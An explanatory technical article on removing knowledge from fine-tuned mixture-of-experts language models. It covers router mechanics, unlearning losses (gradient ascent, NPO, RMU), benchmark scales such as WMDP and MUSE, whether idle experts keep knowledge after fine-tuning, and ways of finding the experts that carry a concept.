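# Removing knowledge from fine-tuned mixture-of-experts models, and whether unused experts can be reached again

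## How sparse models route text to experts, and what unlearning tries to do

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them to process each token (a word or a fragment of a word). This design lets a developer add parameters without adding much computation per token, but it complicates removing knowledge from the model later. In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token, so further training on a topic can act on all of them. In an MoE model, such training acts on the experts that the router selects, and it can change that selection as training proceeds.

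Fine-tuning trains a model further on narrower data, while unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge. After either one, some experts that used to process text about a topic can stop doing so, and the model can answer questions about that topic badly. The bad answers are not enough to tell whether the knowledge those experts held is gone. Training may have overwritten the experts' weights, or the router may have stopped sending them text while their weights stayed much the same.

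### One token through an MoE layer

In a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, each token passes through a stack of layers and is represented at every layer by a vector of numbers called the hidden state. An attention step first mixes in information from other tokens, using the same weights for every token. A dense model then passes the result through a single feed-forward network. An MoE model replaces that network, in some or all layers, with n experts and a router that activates k of them (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, *Slicing and Dicing*, 2026).

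The router is a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state x gives each expert a score, and only the k experts with the highest scores go on to process the token. A softmax function turns those k scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each selected expert computes its output from x, and the layer adds the outputs together in proportion to the weights. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, a paper on unlearning in MoE models, write the layer as

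$$s = \Theta x, \qquad y = \sum_{j \in S} \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i \in S} e^{s_i}}\, f_j(x)$$

where Θ is the router matrix, s the list of scores, S the set of selected experts and f_j(x) the output of expert j. The model adds y to the token's hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer.

A toy layer has four experts and k = 2, and a token's hidden state is (1, 0.5). The router's row for expert 2 is (0.5, 1.0), so expert 2's score is 0.5 × 1 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 1.0. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert in this example returns a single number instead of the vector a real expert would return.

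| Expert | Router row | Score | Weight | Output | Weight if expert 3's score rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | 0.27 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.9 | 0 | −10 | 0.29 |
| 4 | (−1.0, 0.0) | −1.0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Experts 1 and 2 have the highest scores, so the layer returns 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × 10, or about 5.6. If training raises expert 3's score by 0.2, expert 3 overtakes expert 2, and the layer's output falls to roughly zero. Expert 2's weights are unchanged, and it would still return 10 if the router sent it the token.

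Zhu and colleagues use the term selection margin for the gap an unselected expert must close to be selected. In the toy layer the margin is 0.1 for expert 3 and 2.0 for expert 4, so expert 3 needs a much smaller change to be selected. Changes outside the router can also close the gap. If training alters an earlier layer so that the token arrives as (1, 0.35), expert 2's score drops to 0.85 while expert 3's stays at 0.9, so expert 3 replaces expert 2 even though no router weight has changed.

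Papers differ on whether the router applies the softmax before or after selecting the top k experts. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the first paper devoted to unlearning in MoE models, describes a router that applies it to all the experts' scores and then discards those outside the top k. This selects the same experts, since a softmax preserves order, but gives them different weights. In the toy layer, experts 1 and 2 would get 0.57 and 0.21, and the output would shrink to about 4.4. Anyone ranking experts by weight should therefore check which convention a model follows before reusing a threshold from another model.

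### Real sizes and shared experts

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a current open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is far larger than the toy example. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it has 48 layers with 128 experts each, and 8 experts in each layer process any given token. That makes 6,144 experts in all, of which a token passes through 384. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that the base model has 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active per token. The routers, which choose the experts for each token, make up only a small part of that total. With a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the size that Zhu and colleagues give, one router has 128 × 2,048 weights, and all 48 together have about 12.6 million, or 0.04% of the model.

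Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's decisions. The 57-billion-parameter MoE model in the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) has 64 routed experts per layer, of which 8 are active, and 8 shared ones. Shared experts are meant to serve all tasks, leaving the routed ones free for particular kinds of input. Developers have not settled whether this helps. Qwen Team dropped shared experts from Qwen3, and Li and colleagues, who ran more than 2,000 pretraining runs on models of up to 6.6 billion parameters, found that adding one gave equal or worse performance in every configuration with experts of a single size. Shared experts matter for removal because they can never fall out of use, so any knowledge they hold remains available for every token.

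Li and colleagues describe MoE architectures as standard in large language models by 2026, and recent releases fit that description. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) uses Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which activates 10 routed experts per token, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates 8. The hosting company Vultr lists a still larger model, Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters and 512 experts, of which 10 routed experts and one shared expert are active per token. The unlearning experiments use models much smaller than the largest of these. The larger of Zhu and colleagues' two models is Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Zhuang and colleagues left out the biggest models because they lacked the computing power.

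### Three meanings of "unused"

People call an expert unused in three different situations, and each has different consequences for removal.

An expert can be unused on one domain. Zhuang and colleagues fed text on hazardous topics to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects 6 of 64 routed experts per layer, and counted how many tokens each expert received. In each layer, about 6 to 9 experts received most of the tokens. The other 55 or more did little on that text, but these counts don't show how much they are used on other topics. An unlearning procedure should probably leave alone the experts that are idle on the topic to be removed.

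An expert can also become unused after fine-tuning or unlearning, when the router stops selecting it for an input that used to be routed to it. Expert 2 in the toy layer is an example. Researchers call this change an expert selection shift. This is the kind of unused expert that should worry an evaluator, because it once helped the model handle the topic and may do so again if the selection shifts back.

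Lastly, an expert can be unused on all text, meaning that the router hardly ever selects it. Li and colleagues note that, without intervention, routers tend to send tokens to a small subset of experts, and since only selected experts receive training updates, the others get little chance to improve. Developers counter this with a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty during training. A common version multiplies the fraction of tokens each expert receives by the average probability the router gives it, adds up the products and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. With four experts, the penalty is 1 when the load is even and 4 when every token goes to a single expert with probability 1. Qwen3's developers used a variant that balances load over a whole training batch, which they say encourages experts to specialise. Load balancing makes an expert less likely to be idle on all text, but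 it can still be idle on one topic.

All three labels hold only relative to the text used to test the model. No one can run every possible input through a model, so "unused on everything" in practice means unused on every input someone tried. An expert that looks dead on a million tokens of English web text could still be used for a minority language.

### The unlearning objective and its four common forms

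Unlearning starts from a division of the training data. The forget set holds the material whose influence should go, and the retain set holds everything else. In the definition that Zhang, Lin and colleagues use in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the target is the model that would have resulted from training on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would hit the target by construction, but at the scale of language models it usually costs too much. Practical methods fine-tune the existing model on a combined objective instead, which Zhuang and colleagues write as

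$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, D_f the forget set, and D_r the retain set. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss ℓ_r falls as it gets better on the retain set. λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. In practice, the retain set is a sample of text unrelated to the target. Four ways of choosing the two losses recur in the literature on MoE models.

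- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards: each step raises the next-token prediction loss on the forget set, where normal training would lower it. In its plain form it has no retain loss at all.
- Gradient difference keeps that forget loss and adds the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. The model climbs on one set while it descends on the other, and λ fixes the balance.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works with the ratio r between the probability that the model now gives a forget-set answer and the probability it gave before unlearning, and it minimises (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. As r approaches zero this loss levels off, so answers that have already become improbable stop pulling on the weights.
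- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, acts on hidden states and not on output probabilities: it pushes the hidden states that forget-set text produces at a chosen layer away from their original values. A squared-distance penalty holds the hidden states for retain-set text close to those of the original model.

NPO was designed to fix a fault in gradient ascent, which maximises the prediction loss. That loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues observed what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general usefulness drops quickly to zero and it begins to produce gibberish. The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the factor is 1, so the two methods begin with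 the same step. With β = 1, once an answer has become a hundred times less probable, the factor is about 0.02, whereas gradient ascent has no such reduction. As β shrinks towards zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, though the theorem does not rule out eventual collapse.

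Researchers developed these methods for dense models. Zhu and colleagues write that the methods had been validated only on dense models, though Zhuang and colleagues mention one exception, a run in the WMDP paper on the MoE model Mixtral-8×7B, with ad hoc adjustments. The losses are computed from the model's output probabilities or hidden states, and none includes a term for which experts were used. An optimiser can therefore lower the forget loss either by changing an expert or by routing text to other experts, and the loss does not favour changing the expert.

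### The benchmarks and how to read their scales

Most of the evidence on MoE unlearning comes from four tests, and their scales differ enough to mislead a reader who moves between them.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive material. In the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, the set has 3,668 questions and the unlearning method is called RMU. In another version of the paper, the set has 4,157 questions and the method is called CUT. Every question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25%, and an unlearned model should score about the same. A score clearly below 25% would mean that the model still has some trace of the right answers, not that it has forgotten more, because it could not otherwise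 avoid them reliably.

Before any unlearning, Zhuang and colleagues measured 41.9% on WMDP for Qwen1.5-MoE and 38.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Assuming a model either has the answer or picks at random, the two models have about 23% and 17% of the answers. Complete removal would lower their scores to chance, a drop of only 17 and 13 points, so differences of two or three points between methods deserve some suspicion.

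MMLU checks general ability. It is also a four-choice test, so guessing scores about 25%, but it covers many school and university subjects, and a high score after unlearning is the good result. Before unlearning, Qwen1.5-MoE scores 59.8% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 55.5%. The average can hide losses in subjects close to the material being removed. In the version of the WMDP paper that describes CUT, Li and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its scores on two MMLU subjects, virology and computer security, fell steeply. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP and MMLU together to test a new method, with RMU as a baseline.

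RWKU tests the removal of real-world knowledge. Its scores can fall to zero, so a score of 0.25, which would count as success on WMDP, would show only partial removal on RWKU. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scores 0.54 on RWKU before unlearning, and several methods reduce that to 0.00.

MUSE concerns copyrighted text, and Zhu and colleagues report four measures on its news corpus. C1 measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage from the forget set matches the original wording, and C2 measures how well the model answers questions about the content. Both are scored by the longest common sequence of words between the model's text and the true text, and both should fall. C3 compares the model with one that never saw the forget set, so its target is zero and it can be too high or too low. Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from C3. C4 measures how much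 usefulness remains and should stay high.

Zhuang and colleagues chose not to use MUSE because it requires fine-tuning a model on the material before unlearning it. They considered fine-tuning an MoE model so unstable that its effects would be hard to separate from those of unlearning. But anyone whose own model has been fine-tuned faces the same difficulty, which is a reason to use MUSE, the only one of the four tests that reproduces their situation.

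## What fine-tuning leaves in the experts it does not use

Removing a concept from a fine-tuned MoE model starts with what fine-tuning left in place, which can be a great deal. Training changes an expert almost entirely through the tokens the router sends to it, so an expert that handled a topic before fine-tuning and then received little of the new data may keep nearly the same weights.

### How much gradient an expert receives

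The gradient of a weight measures how the loss would respond to a small change in it, and training uses the gradient to decide how to move the weight. If the router does not select an expert for a token, the expert adds nothing to the output. The loss on that token then does not depend on the expert's weights, and their gradient is exactly zero. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, split an expert's gradient into two factors. For a loss averaged over one set of tokens, their result becomes

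$$\nabla_{\theta_j} L = p_j\, \bar g_j$$

where θ_j stands for the weights of expert j, p_j for the fraction of tokens on which the router selects it, and ḡ_j for the average gradient over those tokens alone. If two experts have the same ḡ, one selected for 10% of tokens gets a hundred times the gradient of one selected for 0.1%. An expert that the router never selects gets none.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, derive the same factor and call the effect gradient starvation. They add that an expert with selection probability p also gets only about Tp updates over T steps. That count treats each step as a single token, but real steps are much larger. A step with 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens covers 131,072 tokens, so an expert selected for one token in 10,000 still gets about 13 of them.

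The optimiser further weakens the link between how often an expert is selected and how much its weights change. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so a small but steady gradient can move a weight about as far as a large one. A rarely selected expert can therefore change more than p_j alone would suggest, based on very few tokens. The argument from gradients guarantees that training leaves an expert's weights unchanged only if the expert receives no tokens.

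Few experts go entirely unused in a well-balanced model. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* counts how often each expert was selected over 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and as many of code, in a model with 256 experts per layer. At most one expert in any layer was never selected, and the median was zero. The load was still uneven, with the busiest half of each layer's experts taking 88.8% of the routing weight on Wikipedia text and 81.3% on code. The busiest experts also differed between the two, as the top 64 for Wikipedia text and the top 64 for code overlapped by only 16%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Fine-tuning on code would thus send comparatively few tokens to many of the experts used most for encyclopaedic prose.

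### What weight decay does to an idle expert

One force can act on an expert that no token reaches. Weight decay, a common training setting, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In AdamW, the standard variant of Adam, a step multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. After T steps without any gradient, a weight that started at w₀ has become

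$$w_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T w_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T} w_0$$

With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, a weight decay of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the exponent is −0.003, so the weights shrink by about 0.3%. They all shrink in the same proportion, so their relative sizes don't change. Current experts combine three weight matrices whose effects multiply, so the expert's output shrinks by roughly 1%. Halving the weights at this rate would take 2.3 million steps.

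*Unlocking Every Expert in Domain-Specific Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) used a stronger weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that peaked at 10⁻⁴ and fell to 10⁻⁵. One pass over its 300,000 maths examples, in batches of 512, takes about 586 steps. If the decay worked as in AdamW, the weights of an expert that received no gradient would again have shrunk by about 0.3% over that pass.

Some implementations do not apply even weight decay to idle experts. The optimisers in PyTorch, the most widely used training library, skip any parameter that has no gradient. If the software stores each expert separately and runs only the selected ones, an expert that receives no tokens in a step has no gradient, so weight decay does not change it. If the software stores all of a layer's experts in one array, the idle experts get a gradient of zero, and weight decay still shrinks them.

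The original form of Adam, by contrast, adds the weight decay to the gradient before rescaling. For an idle expert stored in such an array, the decay is then the whole gradient, and rescaling turns it into a step of about the learning rate. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, a weight of 0.02 would lose most of its size within about 1,000 steps, so it is worth checking which optimiser a developer used before assuming that idle experts survived.

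### What can change around an untouched expert

An expert's knowledge may be unusable even if its weights are intact, because the rest of the model has to supply suitable input and use the expert's output.

The router can stop selecting an expert. When the softmax covers only the selected experts, as in the earlier layer formula, an unselected expert's score has no effect on the output. *TradingMoE* (2026), which proposes a remedy, notes that the task loss therefore does not indicate whether an inactive expert's score should rise. But training on other tokens keeps changing the router and can push an expert out, as happened to expert 2 in the toy layer. If the softmax covers all the experts before selection, the unselected ones affect the loss through the normalisation, but this effect does not depend on what they would have returned. *MoB* (2025), a paper on learning tasks one after another,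 uses the term "gater forgetting" for cases where an expert's knowledge may be perfectly preserved but the router no longer sends it the right inputs.

If the developer leaves a load-balancing loss on during fine-tuning, the loss may cause the router to send new data to an idle expert, and training on that data then changes the expert's weights.

Fine-tuning can also change the input to an expert it leaves untouched. Attention, embeddings, normalisation and any shared expert are active for every token (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026), so full fine-tuning updates them at every step. The untouched expert then receives hidden states unlike those it learned to process. These changed hidden states also alter routing in later layers. In *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) found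 that fine-tuning attention shifted expert use more than fine-tuning the experts did.

Later layers also matter because an expert's output affects the answer only through them. If fine-tuning has changed how they respond, the same expert output may no longer lead to the same word.

Ordinary fine-tuning can change routing substantially, though one of the clearer measurements comes from a time-series forecasting model. *AME-TS* (2026) measures the share of a fixed set of inputs that keep their original top expert. In a standard MoE model, that share fell from about 0.73 to about 0.40 during fine-tuning. It is unclear how well this figure carries over to language models.

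Deeper layers probably need closer checking. *SAME* (2026), which trains a multimodal model on a series of tasks, reports that routing uses experts almost evenly in the first layer but strongly favors some by layer 20, and infers that routing drifts more with depth. The usage figures compare tasks, which is weaker evidence than following one task through training. In the comparison of Wikipedia text and code, the difference in expert use also grew with depth. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here runs from 0 to 0.69, rose from 0.135 in the first layer to 0.338 in the last.

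### Full fine-tuning, adapters and ESFT

How much survives by design depends on which weights the developer allowed to train.

| Method | What trains | An expert that the new data never reaches | What can move around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | No gradient, weight decay at most | Everything else in the model |
| Adapters on attention | Small matrices added to the attention weights | Unchanged | Hidden states, and through them the routing |
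| Adapters beside the experts | Small modules added to the MoE layers | Unchanged | Outputs of the MoE layers, and later routing |
| ESFT | A chosen few of the experts | Unchanged | Outputs of the chosen experts, and later routing |

Adapter methods freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones. The best known, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) say in *Parameter-Efficient Routed Fine-Tuning* that people on a tight budget most often apply LoRA to two of the attention matrices, which leaves the MoE layers unchanged. They compared this with adapters that take part in the routing. On OLMoE-1B-7B, with about 4.2 million active trainable parameters in each case, the attention adapters averaged 52.3% over 14 reasoning tests. Giving each of the 64 experts its own adapter and reusing the model's router raised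 the average to 59.4%.

In the second design, an adapter trains only on tokens for which the router selects its expert, so gradient starvation now affects the adapters. The experts keep their original weights however often the router selects them. Deleting the adapters removes knowledge that fine-tuning introduced, provided nobody has merged them into the model, but it leaves all knowledge from pretraining in place.

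Expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT) deliberately freezes the experts that are less relevant to the task. Wang, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced it in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024). They ran 32 sequences of task data through the model and scored each expert by either its affinity score (the average weight the router gave it) or its share of the router's selections. In each layer, they picked the highest-scoring experts until these accounted for 10% of the total affinity score or 20% of the selections. They trained only those experts and froze the router, attention and all other experts, although the router could still send tokens to any expert.

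On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this meant training about 5–15% of the experts and leaving the rest identical to those in the starting model. The version based on affinity scores raised the average over eight tests of maths, code and specialised tasks from 33.6 to 50.2, compared with 51.0 for full fine-tuning and 44.9 for LoRA.

The same experiments give a rough idea of how much factual recall full fine-tuning preserves. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, the original model scored 67.7. It averaged 65.9 after full fine-tuning and 66.5 or 66.7 after ESFT. Full fine-tuning therefore lowered the score by less than two points, even though it trains every weight. But training lasted at most 500 steps, and half the training data was general-purpose. A longer run on narrow data alone might lower the score more.

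ESFT was still in use a year later, when *ExpertWeave* (2025) described a system for serving many ESFT-tuned models, but newer methods have surpassed it in accuracy. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 66.3 on four hard reasoning benchmarks, ESFT 62.7 and their own method 70.2. They describe ESFT as training the router, as ordinary fine-tuning does, but Wang and colleagues froze it, so the comparison may underrate the original method.

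### Whether rarely used experts hold anything worth keeping

A surviving expert is a concern for removal only if it holds knowledge. Two pruning experiments, in which researchers deleted experts and tested the remaining model, seem to give conflicting results on whether it does.

He et al. ranked the experts of GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by how often the router selected them, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Performance fell by more than 10% even when they kept the top 75%. An earlier draft, *Finetuning MoE LLMs with Condenser Experts*, reports that the rarely used experts received only about 10% of selections. The tests it lists were mostly arithmetic word problems. The researchers conclude that rarely used experts hold indispensable knowledge. The drop shows that the model relied on them for something, but deleting an expert also makes the router choose a substitute wherever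 it would have selected that expert, and this disturbance affects later layers. Word problems are also a poor test of whether an expert holds particular facts.

Li and Liu removed far more with hardly any loss. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on 150,000 maths problems and then cut each layer from 128 experts to 64. They kept the experts with the highest saliency scores, calculated by multiplying the router's weight for an expert by the size of the expert's output and averaging over the tokens for which the router selects it. The mean score on six maths competitions fell from 37.85 to 37.73, which is negligible given that changes on single competitions ranged from a fall of 1.56 points to a rise of 0.84.

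The low-saliency experts were active during fine-tuning, however. Li and Liu tracked the half with the lowest saliency on maths before fine-tuning, and its share of the routing rose from 25.7% to 41.6% during training. Those experts therefore received plenty of gradient, so the result applies to busy experts whose work others could take over, not to experts starved of gradient. The 41.6% only approximates the share for the deleted experts, because Li and Liu deleted the half with the lowest saliency after fine-tuning, which may not be the same half.

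Li and Liu's method, UMoE, replaces the low-saliency half of the experts with copies of the other half before fine-tuning. It then adds a little random noise to every expert so that originals and copies can develop differently. The fine-tuned model scored 43.01 on the same competitions, 5.16 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Cutting the model to 64 experts lowered the score to 38.01. It still activated 8 experts per token, so the computation per token was unchanged and the loss came from having fewer distinct experts to choose from. This is reasonable evidence that the extra experts had learned something useful for maths.

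A steady maths score after experts are deleted from the ordinary model shows only that the model can do maths without them. It does not show what those experts held on law, medicine or any other subject, so an expert with low saliency on maths may still hold a concept that a developer wants to remove from a maths-tuned model.

Li and Liu's result probably differs from He and colleagues' because Li and Liu pruned after fine-tuning on the domain they tested, ranked experts by the strength of their contribution, and used a model with many small experts. No published comparison separates the effects of these three choices.

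### Rare facts and the choice of expert

The findings differ for factual questions. Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Awakening Dormant Experts* that routers follow frequent patterns in text and score experts that hold rare facts too low. They call an expert dormant when the router gives it a low score on the current token but it has proved important on other tokens. Their method, Counterfactual Routing, changes which experts the model uses without changing its weights.

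The preparation uses 1,000 tokens of general web text. Hu and colleagues treat the tenth with the highest prediction loss as hard tokens, a stand-in for rare knowledge, and the tenth with the lowest loss as easy tokens. They perturb each layer and compare the effects on the two groups. Layers to which hard tokens are especially sensitive get more active experts, and other layers get fewer, so the total stays about the same. To measure each expert's impact, they switch it off and average the rise in loss over the hard tokens for which the router had selected it. They then rescale the impacts to run from 0 to 1 within each layer. When the model answers questions, it selects experts by the router's probability plus 0.1 times the rescaled impact.

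| Model | Average, normal routing | Average, Counterfactual Routing | TriviaQA, normal routing | TriviaQA, Counterfactual Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.01 | 49.95 | 38.49 | 39.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 38.12 | 43.57 | 42.25 | 41.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33.58 | 35.49 | 29.55 | 33.21 |

The averages cover six scores from TruthfulQA, FACTOR and TriviaQA, all of which test factual accuracy. The mean gain across the three models is 3.1 points. On a larger model with 105 billion parameters, the TriviaQA score rose from 39.95 to 41.62.

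These results are compatible with those of Li and Liu, because the two teams measured different things. Li and Liu deleted experts and tested the model only on the domain it had just been trained on. Hu and colleagues kept every expert and tested whether selecting different ones improves answers to factual questions. An expert can make no difference to competition maths and still determine whether the model recalls an obscure date. Saliency scores computed on maths data would not reflect this, because the tokens on which the date matters never occur in that data.

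More computation does not explain the gains. The total number of active experts stayed about constant, and on TruthfulQA the method beat a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that ran 12 experts per token instead of the usual 8. Choosing different experts, while keeping the number active in each layer the same, produced 1.26 of the 1.94 points gained on that model. Choosing experts at random lowered the average to 44.02. Since no weight changed, the model already contained whatever it used to produce the improved answers. In one example, the model named Lise Meitner as the first woman to win the Nobel Prize in Physics under normal routing, but correctly named Marie Curie under the altered routing.

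It is much less certain that the awakened experts held that knowledge. Marie Curie's prize is well known, and TruthfulQA mostly tests resistance to popular misconceptions. Hu and colleagues also tuned the strength of the intervention on a held-out part of TruthfulQA. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two of the TruthfulQA scores account for 4.75 of the 5.45 points gained. The model's score fell slightly on TriviaQA, the most direct test of recall in the set, and by 2.5 points on grade-school maths problems.

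The impact scores are based on little data. With about 100 hard tokens and 8 of 128 experts active on each, an expert is active on about six tokens on average. An expert that the router selected on none of them has no measured impact, so the procedure has no evidence for activating a truly unused expert. The bonus is also the same for every token. Its maximum of 0.1 is more than ten times the average router probability of 1/128, so the highest-ranked experts may become active on a large share of all text. Part of the gain could then come from using generally helpful experts more often. Giving the same fixed bonus to randomly chosen experts would be a stronger control than random routing, which disrupts every selection at once.

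Other work suggests that how a model selects experts can limit what it does with them. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) reports that models with a tuned router outperformed their base versions on tasks the tuned models had not trained on. Those tasks depend on using information in the prompt, so the improvement isn't evidence of stored facts. To link a fact to a neglected expert, an experimenter would have to show that the model gives the answer when that expert is active and stops giving it when only that expert is switched off and the other selections stay the same.

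## Finding the experts that carry a concept

Testing experts one at a time for a given fact would take 6,144 tests in Qwen3-30B-A3B and would still miss experts that matter only in combination. Researchers therefore use the router's choices to shortlist experts and test only those. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose probe text, usually a sample of the forget set, plus text in the same style on other subjects for comparison.
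2. Run the text through the model and record which experts the router selects for each token in each layer, and with what weights.
3. Turn the record into one score per expert.
4. Set a cut-off that separates the short list from the rest.
5. Switch off or weaken the listed experts, and check that the model loses the concept and little else.

Running the same text through the model from before fine-tuning also helps, if that version is still available, because an expert that fine-tuning pushed out of use scores near zero in the tuned model even if its weights still hold the concept.

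### Two scores and a cut-off

The affinity score, which Zhuang and colleagues took over from ESFT, averages the weight that the router gives an expert:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bar w_i(m)$$

Here M is the number of probe texts and w̄_i(m) the average weight of expert i over the tokens of text m. A token for which the router does not select the expert counts as a weight of zero. The activation frequency ignores the weights and counts selections:

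$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,i \in S_t\,]$$

where N is the number of tokens in all the texts together and S_t the set of experts selected for token t. The affinity score gives a short text as much influence as a long one, while the activation frequency pools all tokens. If the texts are equally long, an expert's affinity score is its activation frequency times its average weight when selected.

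The two scores can rank different experts first. In one example, a layer with eight experts and k = 2 processes a text of ten tokens.

| Expert | Activation frequency | Average weight when selected | Affinity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| F, G and H (each) | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

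Expert A might process most of the text but contribute little to each token, while expert B processes only three tokens but contributes the most to each. Ranking by frequency would then put A first, and ranking by affinity would put B first.

Methods also differ in where they set the cut-off. SEUF, the method of Zhuang and colleagues, by default takes only the expert with the highest affinity score in the whole model. TRACE, the method of Xie and colleagues, uses a standard rule for outliers and keeps every expert whose activation frequency reaches

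$$\tau = Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

Of the experts in all layers combined, a quarter have frequencies below Q₁ and a quarter above Q₃. In the example, Q₁ is 0.1 and Q₃ is 0.3, so the threshold is 0.6 and only expert A passes. SEUF would have chosen expert B. The length of the list can vary under the outlier rule, because a layer that sends the forget set to a few experts contributes several, while a layer that spreads it evenly may contribute none.

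The better score depends on the purpose. An expert's activation frequency scales the gradient it receives from the forget set, so it helps predict which experts unlearning will change. The affinity score is a better indicator of which experts shape the layer's output, but it doesn't account for the size of their outputs. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that a selected expert may still return a vector close to zero. Their measure therefore includes the size of the output, as Li and Liu's saliency score does. If expert A's outputs were twice as large as expert B's, such a score would rank A first again.

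Zhuang and colleagues found that output size did not matter when ranking experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Rankings with and without it had a correlation of 1.0 on WMDP text. Routing weight and contribution size are less closely related in Qwen1.5-MoE. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) reports correlations of 0.56 to 0.74, depending on the layer, between the average routing weight of that model's experts and the size of their contributions. Output size is easy to record in the same run, so there is little reason to leave it out.

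### Evidence that the choice matters

If DeepSeek-V2-Lite used its experts equally, each would receive 9.4% of the tokens, since the router selects 6 of 64. On the WMDP forget text, about 6 to 9 experts per layer took most of the tokens instead. Routing on ordinary text is uneven too, so this concentration alone doesn't tie those experts to hazardous topics. Xie and colleagues plotted each expert's frequency on WMDP text against its frequency on Wikipedia text, and found that experts used heavily on WMDP text were often used little on Wikipedia text.

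Zhuang and colleagues tested the choice of expert by applying RMU to either the expert with the highest affinity score or a random one. Lower benchmark scores mean more forgetting, and the targets are 0.25 on WMDP and 0 on RWKU.

| Model and test | Before unlearning | Top-scoring expert | Random expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
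| Qwen1.5-MoE, RWKU | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RWKU | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

On Qwen1.5-MoE, unlearning the top-scoring expert lowered WMDP accuracy to chance, while unlearning a random one lowered it only about 40% as far. Unlearning the random expert also did less damage, with MMLU accuracy at 59.5%, compared with 53.5% for the top-scoring expert. On RWKU, unlearning the selected expert worked better in both models. But on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, unlearning the random expert produced slightly more forgetting on WMDP. Zhuang and colleagues ran every experiment once, so chance may explain that reversal and part of the other gaps.

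The reversal suggests that unlearning is an unreliable way to locate knowledge. RMU corrupts hidden states, and corrupting the output of an expert that holds none of the answers can apparently lower the score almost to chance.

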